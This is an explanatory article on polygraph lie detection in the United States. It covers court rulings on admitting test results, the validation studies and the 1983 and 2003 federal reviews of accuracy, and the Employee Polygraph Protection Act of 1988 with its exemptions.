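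Only three other justices joined Thomas in two further arguments. First, he wrote that "the jury is the lie detector", and that jurors might defer to an examiner who seemed infallible. Second, he thought that trials would turn into disputes about the examiner's questions, training and scoring. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four of the eight, thought the first argument demeaned jurors. He doubted that a total ban was wise, but agreed that the Constitution allowed it.

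Justice John Paul Stevens, the lone dissenter, pointed to the government's own use of polygraphs. Between 1981 and 1997, the Defense Department had conducted more than 400,000 polygraph examinations in security, counterintelligence and criminal cases. It ran its own school for examiners and told Congress that its standards were very stringent. In Scheffer's case, the government had chosen the examiner, the equipment and the questions, so Stevens thought it was in no position to complain about them afterwards. Meanwhile, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Reply Brief for the United States* cited Iacono and Lykken's survey.

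Thomas answered in a footnote that the government used polygraphs mainly to screen staff and sometimes in investigations, and that the consequences of these uses were less severe than those of a trial. His answer is only partly convincing. Prison is worse than losing a job, but people had lost careers over these tests, and screening is probably where the polygraph is least accurate. Still, Stevens had shown only that the government was inconsistent. Its use of the polygraph doesn't prove that the test works, since an agency may value it only for the admissions it produces.

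In *APA Amicus Brief Submitted to Alaska Court of Appeals*, Vaughan (2014) described *Scheffer* as the only Supreme Court case on whether courts should admit polygraph evidence. Vaughan was general counsel of the American Polygraph Association, which had filed a brief in the case. *Scheffer* left each jurisdiction free to admit or ban the evidence.

### Admission by agreement, and New Mexico

In 2003, Judge Knowles counted 27 states, plus the District of Columbia, that excluded polygraph evidence for all purposes, and 17 states that admitted it at trial if both sides had agreed beforehand. Most of the rest allowed it only in narrow circumstances, such as post-trial hearings. In 2014, *Frye's Backstory* reported that 29 states excluded it, 15 admitted it by agreement, and New Mexico admitted it routinely.

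In states that admit polygraph results by agreement, the prosecution and defence usually sign before the test, when neither knows the result. The side harmed by the result can still cross-examine the examiner. Some courts have argued that the agreement makes the test more accurate, because the person tested has more to fear and the two sides will choose a more impartial examiner, but most courts don't claim this. An agreement cannot make an unreliable method reliable, so these courts are in effect letting both sides take the risk. Wisconsin admitted tests by agreement for seven years but stopped in 1981 because its trial judges had no adequate standards for deciding which tests to admit. Massachusetts, North Carolina and Oklahoma also admitted polygraph evidence for years before returning to a ban.

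New Mexico's Rule 11-707, in force since 1983, by contrast lets a trial judge admit an examiner's opinion without the other side's consent. The examiner needs five years' experience or equivalent academic training, and 20 hours of further training in the year before the test. The examiner must score the charts numerically, ask at least two relevant questions, run at least three charts and record the whole session, including the pretest interview.

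The New Mexico Supreme Court's *N.M. R. Evid. 11-707* (1983) also addresses the concern that an examiner may be friendly to the side that hired them. Under the rule, nobody has to take a polygraph test, but once one side announces that it will use a witness's result, the judge can order the witness to take a second test with the other side's examiner. If the witness refuses, the first result is inadmissible.

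Prosecutors challenged the rule in 2003, when several defendants wanted juries to hear their results. The state's Supreme Court sent the question to Knowles, who heard evidence for seven days and found the test too unreliable to admit. He was particularly struck by an example from Iacono, who testified for the state. Suppose 100 defendants, 90 of them guilty, take a test that is 90 per cent accurate. Nine of the guilty will pass, and so will nine of the ten innocent. Defence lawyers will present only the passes, so half of the defendants who use a test result in court will be guilty.

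Minzner, writing for a unanimous court in 2004, accepted the arithmetic but drew the opposite conclusion. She reasoned that passing the test raised such a defendant's chance of being truthful from one in ten to one in two, so the result had some value as evidence, and the prosecutor could explain its limits to the jury. This is correct but incomplete, because jurors who hear an examiner say that the test is 90 per cent accurate may think there is a 90 per cent chance that the defendant is truthful. Knowles had recommended that, if courts admitted the test, examiners should not give such figures when first presenting their results.

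Minzner was more favorable to the polygraph elsewhere. She treated scientists' continuing debate about it in journals as enough to satisfy the peer review requirement. She also thought it unfair for officials who relied on polygraphs in their own decisions to oppose them when an accused person had passed.

New Mexico's judges still apply the rule. The New Mexico Court of Appeals (2021) ordered a new trial for a man accused of abusing a child because the trial judge had wrongly excluded his polygraph examiner, whom the appeals court called the key defence witness. In May 2025, in *State of New Mexico v. Jacoby Stevens*, the same court took up a dispute over whether prosecutors must collect and hand over the raw data from a police polygraph examination (Yohalem, 2025).

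### Whether exclusion protected the public

In the cases that made the law on lie-detector evidence, the person asking to admit it was usually a defendant who had passed the test, as in both Frye and Scheffer. Excluding the evidence did not protect these defendants. Exclusion must also have stopped prosecutors from telling juries about failed tests, which may have protected many people, but this effect is hard to measure because law reports contain little about evidence that nobody offered.

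Judges controlled the use of polygraphs only in their own courtrooms, and not always even there. Minzner collected rulings that let police consider polygraph results when deciding whether to arrest someone, and let magistrates consider them when issuing warrants. Prison officials could use them in disciplinary hearings. A trial judge could use a polygraph result to decide how much an embezzler should repay. Most states let courts make polygraph tests a condition of probation.

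Confessions were the largest gap in the ban on polygraph evidence. *Frye's Backstory* points out that jurors who had to judge whether a confession was reliable would not learn that the police had used a polygraph to get it. The ban kept the examiner's opinion from the jury, but it could also hide the pressure behind a false confession.

Excluding lie-detector evidence also let its proponents avoid some awkward questions in court. Lepore found that during the First World War, Marston had tested eighteen Black messengers in a Washington office building to find out who had stolen some surgical instruments. The test failed, and he never published the results. If McCoy had let him testify, a well-prepared prosecutor could have asked him about it under oath.

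But prosecutors are not always well prepared. In 1995 a federal judge in Arizona agreed to let a jury hear, with strict limits, that a defendant had passed a polygraph test. The prosecutor called no expert to dispute the theory behind the test and did not contest the defence expert's error rate. That same year a federal judge in New Mexico approved polygraph evidence in a tax case after hearing mainly from the same expert, but the government dropped the charges before a jury could hear it.

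Cross-examination can therefore expose a weak method only if the other side has the knowledge and money to challenge it. Both sides had these in New Mexico in 2003. After a week of evidence from the leading experts on each side, Knowles called the laboratory research "woefully inadequate" for use in court. *Frye* had let judges avoid this kind of examination for seventy years.

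## Validation studies and the official reviews of 1983 and 2003

Evidence on whether polygraph examiners can tell liars from truthful people comes mainly from the laboratory research that Judge Knowles found inadequate and from police case files. In both kinds of study, researchers compare examiners' opinions with the truth, but they establish the truth in very different ways.

### Mock crimes and real cases

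In a typical laboratory study, the researcher has some volunteers commit a mock crime, such as taking money from a desk, and others not. An examiner then tests them all without knowing who did what. Because the researcher assigned the roles, the researcher knows which volunteers were lying. Psychologists still use this design. In a 2026 experiment, *Evaluating eye-tracking as a method for deception detection against the polygraph*, a professional examiner gave every participant a concealed information test about a mock theft. A computer presented the items to limit the examiner's influence.

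A mock crime cannot reproduce a suspect's fear of prison. Only one of the laboratory studies that the National Research Council reviewed put anything at stake that mattered to the volunteers' future, and that study was too small to be of much use. Supporters of the polygraph argue that low stakes make the test look less accurate than it is, because guilty people should react more strongly to the relevant questions when they have more to lose. But innocent people may also react more strongly when the stakes are higher.

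The committee found neither theory nor data that could settle this question. It still thought that laboratory studies overestimate accuracy, partly because new medical diagnostic tests usually do worse in ordinary clinics than in their first trials. Those trials have expert staff and patients who either clearly have the disease or clearly don't.

In a field study, researchers compare polygraph results from real investigations with what later emerged about each case. The stakes are real, but the researchers have to rely on a confession, a court's verdict or a panel's reading of the case file to decide who was lying. They often have a second examiner score the charts without knowing the facts of the case, but this cannot undo any effect the first examiner's suspicions had on the questioning.

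### What happens when confessions decide the truth

Most field studies rely on confessions. This seems sensible, but suspects often confess because they have just failed a polygraph test. The National Research Council gave an example with 300 guilty suspects, of whom 200 fail the test and 100 pass. Police press the ones who fail, and 30 per cent of them confess, compared with 10 per cent of those who pass. If nobody can establish the truth about the rest, a researcher will see only the suspects in the second row:

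| | Failed the test | Passed the test | Share who failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All guilty suspects | 200 | 100 | 67% |
| Guilty suspects who confessed | 60 | 10 | 86% |

The examiner missed 100 guilty people, but the study includes only ten of them. The test appears to catch 86 per cent of liars when it really catches 67 per cent.

In principle, this bias can make a worthless test look perfect. Suppose the police have 80 burglaries with two suspects each, one guilty and one innocent, and the examiner secretly decides every result by tossing a coin. The examiner tests the two suspects in random order and interrogates the first one who fails. Guilty suspects confess under interrogation, innocent ones do not, and the police drop the case if the interrogation produces no confession.

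On average, 30 of the 80 cases will end in a confession. In 20 of them, the examiner tested the guilty suspect first. In the other ten, the innocent suspect went first and passed. A researcher who studies the solved cases will find that all 30 guilty suspects failed and all ten innocent suspects who were tested passed. The researcher will conclude that the coin is never wrong, because its mistakes are all in the 50 unsolved cases.

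In real investigations, some suspects confess after passing, and police solve some cases with other evidence, so the bias in actual studies must be smaller than this. The National Research Council thought there was too little evidence to say how large it is.

### The 1983 review

In 1983, Congress asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to review the research. The Reagan administration was then expanding polygraph testing of federal employees, partly through a presidential directive. OTA's advisory panel included David Lykken, a critic of the test; David Raskin, a psychologist who defended it; and the president of a polygraph firm.

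Six earlier reviews of field studies had put the polygraph's average accuracy anywhere from 64 to 98 per cent. OTA found ten field studies and 14 laboratory studies of the comparison question test that met minimum scientific standards. All of them concerned specific incidents. OTA's *Conclusions*, the last chapter of the review, gives these averages, with the range across studies in brackets:

| | Field studies | Laboratory studies |
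|---|---|---|
| Guilty people judged deceptive | 86.3% (70.6–98.6%) | 63.7% (35.4–100%) |
| Guilty people judged truthful | 10.2% (0–29.4%) | 10.4% (0–28.7%) |
| Innocent people judged truthful | 76% (12.5–94.1%) | 57.9% (32–91%) |
| Innocent people judged deceptive | 19.1% (0–75%) | 14.1% (2–50.7%) |

Examiners scored much lower in the laboratory mostly because OTA counted every inconclusive result as an error, since the examiner had not correctly identified the person. Examiners gave no opinion on about 27 per cent of the laboratory volunteers, compared with about 4 per cent of people in the field studies. Without the inconclusive results, the laboratory averages rise to about 86 per cent correct for guilty people and 80 per cent for innocent people, compared with 89 and 80 per cent in the field.

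OTA's method counts inconclusive results against examiners, which is harsh when they can repeat the test the next day. But if researchers leave those results out, examiners can raise their scores by declining to judge difficult cases. Readers can compare two accuracy figures for the polygraph only if they know how the researchers treated inconclusive results.

The results behind these averages also varied widely between studies. In one field study, examiners cleared only one in eight innocent people. OTA therefore declined to give a single figure for the polygraph's accuracy. It concluded that the comparison question test did better than chance in criminal investigations, but with error rates that could be considered significant.

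OTA found only four relevant studies of screening, and none tested whether the polygraph worked for the administration's intended purposes. In one, from 1975, different examiners agreed closely when they read applicants' charts, which is evidence of reliability but not of validity. In another, from 1981, examiners correctly detected 75 per cent of deceptive answers, but the subjects were students and the questions were unrelated to national security. The CIA told OTA that it had classified research supporting its use of the polygraph, but OTA did not review it.

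OTA also calculated the effect of a low base rate. If one of 1,000 employees was leaking secrets, a test that was 95 per cent accurate would fail about 50 innocent people, and one that was 99 per cent accurate would fail about ten.

### The 2003 review

Twenty years later, the National Research Council's committee had far more research to work with, but much of it was poor. The committee found 194 separate studies. It looked for those that described the procedure well enough for someone else to repeat it, established the truth independently, included both guilty and innocent people, and had the charts scored by someone who did not know who was guilty. Only 57 studies met its minimum standards and gave usable figures. Few of these were good enough to win funding from the main US science agencies.

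The committee measured accuracy with an index that allows for different cut-offs between passing and failing. The *accuracy index* is the area under a curve that plots, for each possible cut-off, the share of liars who fail against the share of truthful people who fail. It is 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen liar's chart will look more deceptive than a randomly chosen truthful person's.

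The National Research Council reported a median index of 0.86 in 52 laboratory data sets (3,099 examinations) and 0.89 in seven field data sets (582 examinations). The middle half of all the results lay between 0.81 and 0.91. Chance or flawed study designs could not plausibly explain figures so far above 0.5. But the results varied widely. Among studies in which about 10 per cent of truthful people failed, the share of liars who failed ranged from 43 to 100 per cent.

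The committee concluded that specific-incident tests could tell lies from truth at rates "well above chance, though well below perfection" in people like those in the studies, who had not trained to beat the test. It believed that the tests were less accurate in real investigations than the studies suggested, though it could not say by how much. It also found no sign that accuracy had improved over the years.

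Nearly all of this evidence concerned specific incidents, and the committee said that applying it to screening was not justified. Four of the 57 studies imitated screening by asking general questions, but the liars in them had been instructed to commit a particular mock offence and had done so. They knew exactly what they were lying about, whereas employees asked such general questions may not.

One such study tested the Department of Energy's format for detecting spies and saboteurs. The format's accuracy index was 0.90, but the study's procedure favoured the test. When a truthful volunteer failed, the examiner looked for another explanation of the reactions and could have the volunteer removed from the study. Nobody looked for reasons to remove liars who had failed. Removing truthful volunteers could hide false positives, much as relying on confessions hides errors in field studies.

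In several screening experiments, examiners who correctly judged that a person was lying could not reliably tell which question the person had lied about. An examiner who follows up on the wrong question may get an admission about something trivial and miss the serious offence.

The only study of real screening that the committee found covered 769 applicants for security jobs at Atlanta's airport in the 1990s. The examiners asked about convictions, bankruptcy and recent marijuana use, and scored the charts by impression. The accuracy index was 0.81, well above chance but lower than in three-quarters of the studies the committee used. The Atlanta study did not meet the committee's minimum standards.

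The National Research Council committee also worried about who paid for the research. Most of the money came from agencies that used the polygraph, and the Defense Department institute that sponsored studies also trained examiners. The committee had heard reports of agencies suppressing findings and removing researchers, mostly in the early 1990s, but did not investigate them. Two agencies failed to give the committee unclassified studies it had asked for. However, when the committee compared studies by source of funding, it found little difference in their results.

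### Ten thousand employees and ten spies

In the committee's example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, the test has an accuracy index of 0.90, which is near the top of the usual range. With a low cut-off, 80 per cent of the spies and 16 per cent of the loyal employees fail, while with a high one, 20 per cent of the spies and 0.4 per cent of the loyal employees fail.

The same figures also show how little some common measures of accuracy mean when spies are rare. The last column of this table shows what would happen if the agency passed everybody without a test:

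| | Low cut-off | High cut-off | No test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies who fail | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Loyal employees who fail | 1,598 | 39 | 0 |
| Share of all results that are correct | 84.0% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Spies among those who pass | 1 in 4,197 | 1 in 1,245 | 1 in 1,000 |

An agency that used the high cut-off could truthfully claim that 99.5 per cent of its results were correct, but clearing every employee without a test would be correct 99.9 per cent of the time. Passing the test would lower the chance that an employee was a spy only slightly, from one in 1,000 to one in 1,245. A pass with the low cut-off is stronger evidence that an employee is not a spy, but the agency would have to investigate 1,606 people to find eight spies.

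By contrast, if half of 1,000 criminal suspects were guilty and the police used the low cut-off, 400 guilty and 80 innocent people would fail. Five out of six people who failed would therefore be guilty.

Doctors also screen people with imperfect tests, but they can usually follow a positive result with a better test. The National Research Council pointed out that no such follow-up test exists for the polygraph. It thought that if agencies screened employees this way at all, they should treat a failed test only as a reason to investigate further. For the Department of Energy, it called the choice between failing too many loyal employees and missing too many security threats unacceptable, though it accepted that screening might still be of some use.

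### The examiners' own review

The American Polygraph Association, the largest professional body for examiners, decided in 2007 that from 2012 its members must use techniques with published support. Research had to show average accuracy of at least 90 per cent for tests meant as evidence in court and at least 80 per cent for those used in investigations. In either case, no more than 20 per cent of results could be inconclusive. *Meta-Analytic Survey of Criterion Accuracy of Validated Polygraph Techniques* (Gougler, Nelson and colleagues, 2011) pooled earlier studies to identify which techniques qualified.

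They included a technique only if at least two published studies supported it and the researchers had used a recognizable question format and scoring method. They accepted articles from the association's own journal, including those from before 2003, when it introduced expert peer review. They left out experiments in which people deliberately tried to beat the test. Thirty-eight studies qualified, covering 3,723 examinations. The last column below converts their results to OTA's method, which counts inconclusive results as errors:

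| Type of test | Correct, leaving out inconclusives | Inconclusive | Correct, counting inconclusives as errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single issue, one event | 89.0% | 11.0% | about 79% |
| Several issues | 85.0% | 12.5% | about 74% |
| All techniques | 86.9% | 12.8% | about 76% |

These totals leave out two techniques that each scored 99.4 per cent. Their developers and owners had run and taken part in some of the studies. For one technique, the committee at first received only the scores that had turned out to be correct. In a small study of the other, one of the six truthful participants made a false confession. The researchers removed that person and reported perfect accuracy. Gougler and colleagues advised caution with both techniques but kept them on the list of techniques that met the association's standard.

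They also acknowledged that reliance on confessions could have inflated the results, and noted that the one study confirmed entirely by confessions had found nearly perfect accuracy. They could not show that every technique cleared truthful people at a rate better than chance. They found no significant differences between the remaining techniques and called the association's own accuracy categories "arbitrary, not empirically founded, and scientifically meaningless".

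The overall figure was also lower than many examiners were used to. One supporter's reviews had put accuracy at 98 per cent in 1973, 91 per cent in 1977 and 88 per cent in 1989. The American Polygraph Association's *Frequently Asked Questions about Validated Techniques and the Meta-Analysis* (2012) included the question of whether the polygraph had become less accurate. A simpler explanation for the falling figures is that later reviewers were stricter about which studies they accepted.

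### Disputes since 2018

The association's 87 per cent looks similar to the National Research Council's medians of 0.86 and 0.89, and supporters of the polygraph have cited the council's report as confirmation that the test is highly accurate. In *Current status of forensic lie detection with the comparison question technique*, Iacono and Ben-Shakhar (2019) called this a misrepresentation. They reviewed the research published since 2003 and concluded that its quality had changed little and that the test's error rate was still unknown.

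The accuracy index is easy to misread because it looks like a percentage. In *The Polygraph*, a recent debate hosted by CREST, a British centre for security research, the forensic psychiatrist Don Grubin said that the National Research Council had found accuracy of 80 to 90 per cent for single-issue tests. He seems to have taken the index for the percentage of correct results, which the committee had warned against. In the example of the ten spies, a test with an index of 0.90 gives 84 per cent correct results with one cut-off and 99.5 per cent with the other.

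Grubin's opponent in the debate, the psychologist Aldert Vrij, complained that practitioners quote accuracy figures of 80 to 90 per cent from tests about specific incidents as if they also applied to much vaguer tests. Vrij thinks highly of the concealed information test, much less of the comparison question test, and least of tests with no specific incident. The National Research Council's figures only weakly support his ranking of the first test above the second. The median accuracy index was 0.88 for concealed information tests and 0.85 for comparison question tests, a difference that could have been due to chance.

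The fullest reply to the critics is *A comprehensive meta-analysis of the comparison question polygraph test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021), which pooled 138 datasets, more than two-fifths of them newer than the 2003 review. Handler had also worked on the association's 2011 report. In a group of typical studies, 86 per cent of examiners' decisions were correct, excluding inconclusive results. Honts and colleagues compared this with unaided judgement, which is right only about 54 per cent of the time. This is a fair point in the polygraph's favour, but detectives also have witnesses and physical evidence, and the National Research Council found almost no research on what the polygraph adds to other methods.

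Honts and colleagues also tried to settle whether the stakes affect the polygraph's accuracy. They measured accuracy as the correlation between the truth and the test result, which was 0.76 in field studies and 0.64 in experiments. They concluded that mock crimes slightly underestimate the polygraph's accuracy, because the test works better on people with more at stake.

Their data fit another explanation at least as well. Almost all of the field studies relied on confessions, which could produce the same gap even if the stakes made no difference. Experiments avoid this problem. In those, the correlation was 0.66 when volunteers could win or lose something and 0.61 when they could not, a difference that was not statistically significant. But a small reward is a poor substitute for the threat of prison, so these experiments cannot rule out an effect of high stakes.

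Honts and colleagues also responded to the confession problem by pointing to two field studies of pairs of people whose accounts contradicted each other, so that one of each pair was presumably lying. If both passed or both failed, the examiner must have made a mistake, which researchers could see without a confession. The correlations in these studies were 0.72 and 0.80, no lower than the average of 0.71 for field studies. If confessions greatly inflated the usual results, one would expect these correlations to be lower.

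This is the best evidence that the bias may be modest, but it comes from only two studies, and two people can contradict each other without either lying. Ben-Shakhar and Iacono disputed the method in *Fallacies in the estimation of the validity of the Comparison Question Polygraph* (2021). Avital Ginton, who wrote one of the two studies, had defended it the year before.

Honts defends the test but has criticized how the FBI uses it. An FBI supervisor testified in a 2016 criminal case that the bureau worried far more about passing guilty people than about failing innocent ones. It also treated inconclusive results as signs of deception. Honts estimated that only 17 per cent of innocent people tested under this policy would avoid an interrogation. Even if examiners can reach 86 per cent accuracy in research, an agency that sets its cut-off this way will accuse most of the innocent people it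 tests.

Better field research is possible. The National Research Council suggested that agencies could send examiners trained actors posing as job applicants, or show examiners another person's tracings in some tests to see whether the real ones made any difference. It recognized that agencies might refuse because such trials would be expensive, examiners who trusted the polygraph might think it wrong to withhold real results, and mistakes could lead to lawsuits. Medical researchers had faced similar obstacles and overcome many of them. But in 2021, Honts and colleagues still found field study methods "surprisingly and disturbingly invariant", with nearly all the studies using confessions to decide who had lied.

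## Private employers and the Employee Polygraph Protection Act

The field studies that OTA reviewed in 1983 concerned suspects in specific cases, but by then most Americans who took polygraph tests were applying for jobs or trying to keep them. Congress had to decide whether employers could go on using a test that scientists had hardly studied in the workplace.

### The testing boom

A federal privacy commission estimated that 300,000 people took polygraph tests in 1974, according to Cullen's (1990) law review article, *The Specific Incident Exemption of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act*. By 1988 the annual number of tests had passed two million, according to the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), a report on the Senate's version of the bill. These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the first counts people and the second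 counts tests, but testing had clearly grown fast. More than half of retail businesses used the polygraph, according to a 1985 House report.

Employers worried mainly about theft by their own staff. Estimates of their annual losses ranged from $9.2 billion to $50 billion, which suggests that nobody knew the true figure.

The Senate committee's data suggested that about 70 per cent of the tests were given to job applicants and 15 per cent to employees chosen at random. Only the remaining 15 per cent were given to investigate a specific incident, the purpose for which there was some evidence of validity.

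Most applicants took the relevant-irrelevant test, and the whole examination often lasted no more than 15 minutes. F. Lee Bailey, a defence lawyer who championed the polygraph, told the committee that these were not polygraph tests and that a proper one took several hours. The committee found no credible study showing that the typical private examination was accurate.

Examiners asked about much more than theft. Cullen recounts that the Adolph Coors brewery asked employees whether they were communists, whether they had ever been involved with homosexuals and how much they owed on their homes.

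According to one estimate published in a Senate hearing, three out of four job applicants admitted during polygraph examinations that they had stolen from previous employers. But if that many applicants admit to some theft, an admission does little to identify those who will steal in future.

### How many honest workers failed

One witness calculated for the Senate committee that examiners wrongly labelled at least 400,000 honest workers deceptive every year, and that these workers suffered at work as a result. In its report, the committee estimated that its bill would spare 100,000 to 300,000 people a year from wrongly losing job opportunities, but acknowledged that the estimates it had received varied widely.

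These numbers depend on the error rate, which nobody had measured for short tests of applicants. In the committee's example, a 95 per cent accurate test fails 47 innocent people in every 1,000 tested, which implies that about 50 of the 1,000 are deceptive. At that rate, two million tests would produce about 95,000 false positives. To produce 400,000, the test would have to fail about 21 per cent of truthful people. OTA's average false positive rate for field studies of specific incidents was 19 per cent, so the witness's figure was not absurd.

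But a false positive did not always lead to a lost job or a rejected application. Some employers said they used the test as only one part of a larger investigation, and some applicants would have been turned down anyway. The estimates are good evidence that examiners failed a great many honest people, but they cannot show whether the number who lost work was closer to 100,000 or 400,000.

The hearings were also selective about witnesses. In the House Committee on Education and Labor's *Polygraph Testing in the Private Work Force* (1987), Steve Gunderson, the senior Republican on the subcommittee, complained that people who had testified in the previous Congress could not testify again. He did not strongly support the polygraph, but he wanted both sides to be able to present their case again.

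### Why state laws failed

By 1988 most states had some law on polygraph tests at work. Twelve states and the District of Columbia barred most private employers from requiring or requesting a test. Ten more let employers request one but not require it. Nine had no such law, and the rest licensed examiners, regulated the tests or did both.

Employers could avoid the stricter laws by moving the test, or the job, across a state line. An applicant for a sales job in Maryland told the Senate committee that he had refused a polygraph test, as Maryland law allowed. The company replied that it would assign him to one of its Virginia stores, where he would have to take one. He then took the test in Maryland from a Virginia examiner. At the same hearing, the company said proudly that nobody had ever found it in violation of the Maryland law.

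The Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources also found that states often failed to enforce their laws and that many workers did not know their rights. Unions had won some protection through bargaining, and the United Food and Commercial Workers said that 90 per cent of its contracts prohibited polygraph testing. But union contracts did little for job applicants, who took most of the tests. The Teamsters' main trucking agreement, for example, barred polygraph tests of employees but allowed them for applicants.

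### Almost fifty bills

From 1973 onwards, members of Congress introduced almost 50 bills to ban, restrict or regulate private polygraph testing. Many opponents of a federal law did not defend the test. Senator Dan Quayle, who opposed the 1988 bill, denied having "any belief in the validity of the polygraph" but argued that hiring and firing were matters for states, employers and unions. Senator Strom Thurmond made a similar argument and pointed out that 33 states had passed legislation on the subject since 1980. The Maryland case is a good answer to both senators, since no state could control what an employer did in a neighbouring state.

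Supporters of a federal law also disagreed about which employers to exempt. In the Congress that ended in 1986, the House passed a ban that exempted five industries, and a Senate committee approved one that exempted none. The session ended before the full Senate could act. In November 1987 the House voted 254 to 158 to pass another ban, which exempted two industries.

Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Orrin Hatch, a Republican, then introduced a bill that regulated tests by type instead of by industry. It banned screening tests but let any employer use the polygraph, under strict conditions, to investigate a specific loss. Associations of bankers, grocers, restaurants, retailers and railroads that had opposed the House bill supported this one. The committee approved it by 13 to 3, and the Senate passed it by 69 to 27 in March 1988.

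In a CIA memo released as *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), an official told the agency's director of security that both houses had the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. This was wrong, because the House bill had received 254 of 412 votes, which is less than two-thirds. Supporters therefore needed a bill that President Reagan would sign. Cullen reports that commentators doubted he would accept the House version, and that the administration found the Senate's more agreeable. The two houses agreed on a combined text in June, and Reagan signed it on 27 June 1988.

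### The employers' case

The Senate committee thought employers had two plausible arguments. The first was that the prospect of a test deterred theft. The committee replied that its bill preserved this deterrent, since an employer could still ask for a test after a loss. It had also seen no evidence that businesses lost more to employee theft, or charged higher prices, in states that banned testing.

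This comparison is weaker than it sounds because the committee had also found that employers evaded the state bans. Some businesses in those states may therefore still have benefited from any deterrent effect of the polygraph. The committee did not describe any study that compared similar shops with and without testing. It could fairly conclude only that employers had not shown that testing reduced their losses.

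Employers also argued that a test let innocent workers clear themselves. The committee kept this option too, but warned that false positives were common enough to make it risky, since an innocent cashier who volunteers and fails is worse off than before.

Some companies also claimed that the polygraph was as much as 95 per cent accurate, according to the chairman of the House subcommittee, but the American Medical Association told the Senate committee that it did only somewhat better than chance. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (Cross, 1989) reports that the American Polygraph Association wanted strict standards for training and testing examiners instead of a ban.

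### What the Act prohibits and permits

The U.S. *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or any similar mechanical or electrical device used to give a "diagnostic opinion" about a person's honesty. The Senate committee wanted the definition to cover devices that nobody had invented yet.

The Act bars most private employers from requiring, requesting or suggesting a lie detector test. The ban goes further than ten earlier state laws, which had allowed employers to request a test. Employers also may not ask about the results of a past test or punish anyone for refusing to take a test. The Labor Department can fine violators up to $10,000, and workers and applicants can sue.

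The exception for specific incidents covers only the polygraph, not voice analysers or other devices. To use it, an employer must be investigating a particular economic loss or injury to the business, such as a theft. The employee must have had access to the missing property, and the employer must reasonably suspect them of involvement. Before the test, the employer must explain all of this to the employee in a signed statement.

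The employee can consult a lawyer before each phase of the test, read the relevant questions in advance and stop at any time. The examiner may not ask about religion, race, politics, sex or unions. The test must last at least 90 minutes, and an examiner may give no more than five a day. Congress aimed these two limits at the 15-minute tests that Bailey had dismissed.

An employer who uses this exception may not fire or discipline someone for a test result, or for refusing to take the test, without additional supporting evidence. But that evidence can include the evidence that justified the test and anything the employee admits during it. Cullen concluded that an employer who had met the conditions for giving a test might therefore be able to act on the result alone.

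Congress also exempted two industries. Firms that supply guards, armoured cars or alarm systems may test applicants who would protect certain facilities or valuables. Companies that make or distribute controlled drugs may test applicants who would have direct access to the drugs, and may test employees when investigating losses. These employers may not base a decision solely on a failed test, but Cullen thought this rule protected nobody, because an employer could always find another reason. A nuclear plant that rejected a would-be guard for failing the test could cite his work experience instead.

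The Act therefore follows the evidence of validity only in part:

| Who takes the test | Evidence of validity in 1988 | Rule under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants to most private employers | Little or none | Banned |
| Private employees chosen at random | Little or none | Banned |
| Private employees suspected in a specific incident | Some | Polygraph allowed, with conditions |
| Applicants for certain security and drug-industry jobs | Little or none | Polygraph allowed, with conditions |
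| Government applicants and employees | Some for specific incidents, little or none for screening | Outside the Act |

The Senate committee's bill was closer to the research because it exempted neither the security industry nor the drug industry. The House wanted both exemptions, and the final law included them. Dishonest guards and pharmacists may do more damage than dishonest shop assistants, but a screening test is no better at detecting them.

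### The exemption for governments

The Act does not restrict federal, state and local governments from testing their own staff. Federal agencies can also test certain contractors in intelligence and defence work. Quayle complained that the Senate bill banned screening tests "except where screening is important", and Thurmond asked how senators would explain the double standard to their constituents.

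The committee's main reason for exempting government employers was that the Constitution protects public employees, but not private ones, from their employers. It cited a unanimous 1987 decision in which the Texas Supreme Court ruled that a state agency had violated its employees' privacy by using the polygraph. The difference in protection is real, but the Texas ruling did not bind federal agencies or other states, and a government can override the right to privacy when it has a compelling need. That right also does not depend on whether a test is accurate, and accuracy was the committee's main ground for banning private screening.

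The committee also said that the overwhelming evidence of abuse came from the private sector. But its hearings were about the private sector, so they were unlikely to turn up much evidence from government workers.

The committee justified the exemption for national security contractors by citing the government's compelling interest in protecting secrets and the Defense Department's strict rules. It said that under those rules tests were voluntary, nobody could be fired for refusing or failing, and officials never relied on a result without corroboration. These safeguards address some of the concerns about unfairness, but they applied to only one department, while the Act also exempted every city and state. The need to protect secrets is a reason to want an accurate test, since a spy who passes can do great harm, but it is not evidence that the polygraph is accurate.

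The final negotiations between the two houses offer a more ordinary explanation for the exemption, and a better one than any of the committee's arguments about the test. According to Cullen, the negotiators noted that neither committee handling the bill had jurisdiction over public employers or intelligence contractors, and they left the matter to committees that did.

### Fewer polygraph tests, more questionnaires

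Cullen and Cross both wrote that the Act would eliminate about 85 per cent of private polygraph tests. That figure adds the Senate committee's 70 per cent for applicant tests to its 15 per cent for random tests. It is a forecast, not a count of tests after the law took effect, and it includes applicants whom security and drug companies could still test. Even so, the Act made the largest uses of the polygraph illegal for most employers, so testing very likely fell steeply.

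Employers still wanted to know whom they could trust with money. Cross described employers turning to background checks, recorded telephone interviews and written honesty tests, which the Act did not cover. The Senate committee had not restricted written tests because it had heard few complaints about them. Quayle found this odd "in the extreme" and said the sponsors could have found complaints if they had looked.

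In 1990 the Office of Technology Assessment reviewed written honesty tests at the request of the House Committee on Education and Labor, and the American Polygraph Association (1990) reprinted the review in its journal. An estimated 5,000 to 6,000 businesses used the tests, mostly to hire for jobs such as shop clerk. The tests had existed since the 1920s, but many people believed that the polygraph ban had revived interest in them.

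Some tests included direct questions about honesty, for example whether it is stealing to take small items home from work. Others concealed their purpose with questions about personality, such as how often applicants blushed or whether they made their beds. Publishers typically gave employers a simple verdict, such as "recommend" or "do not recommend", and usually did not tell applicants their scores.

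To check such a test, researchers must find out which hires later steal, but employers never catch most thieves. Some studies therefore used lateness, absence or supervisors' ratings, which are easier to record but not the same as dishonesty. Most of the researchers worked for the companies that sold the tests, and independent researchers had not repeated their studies.

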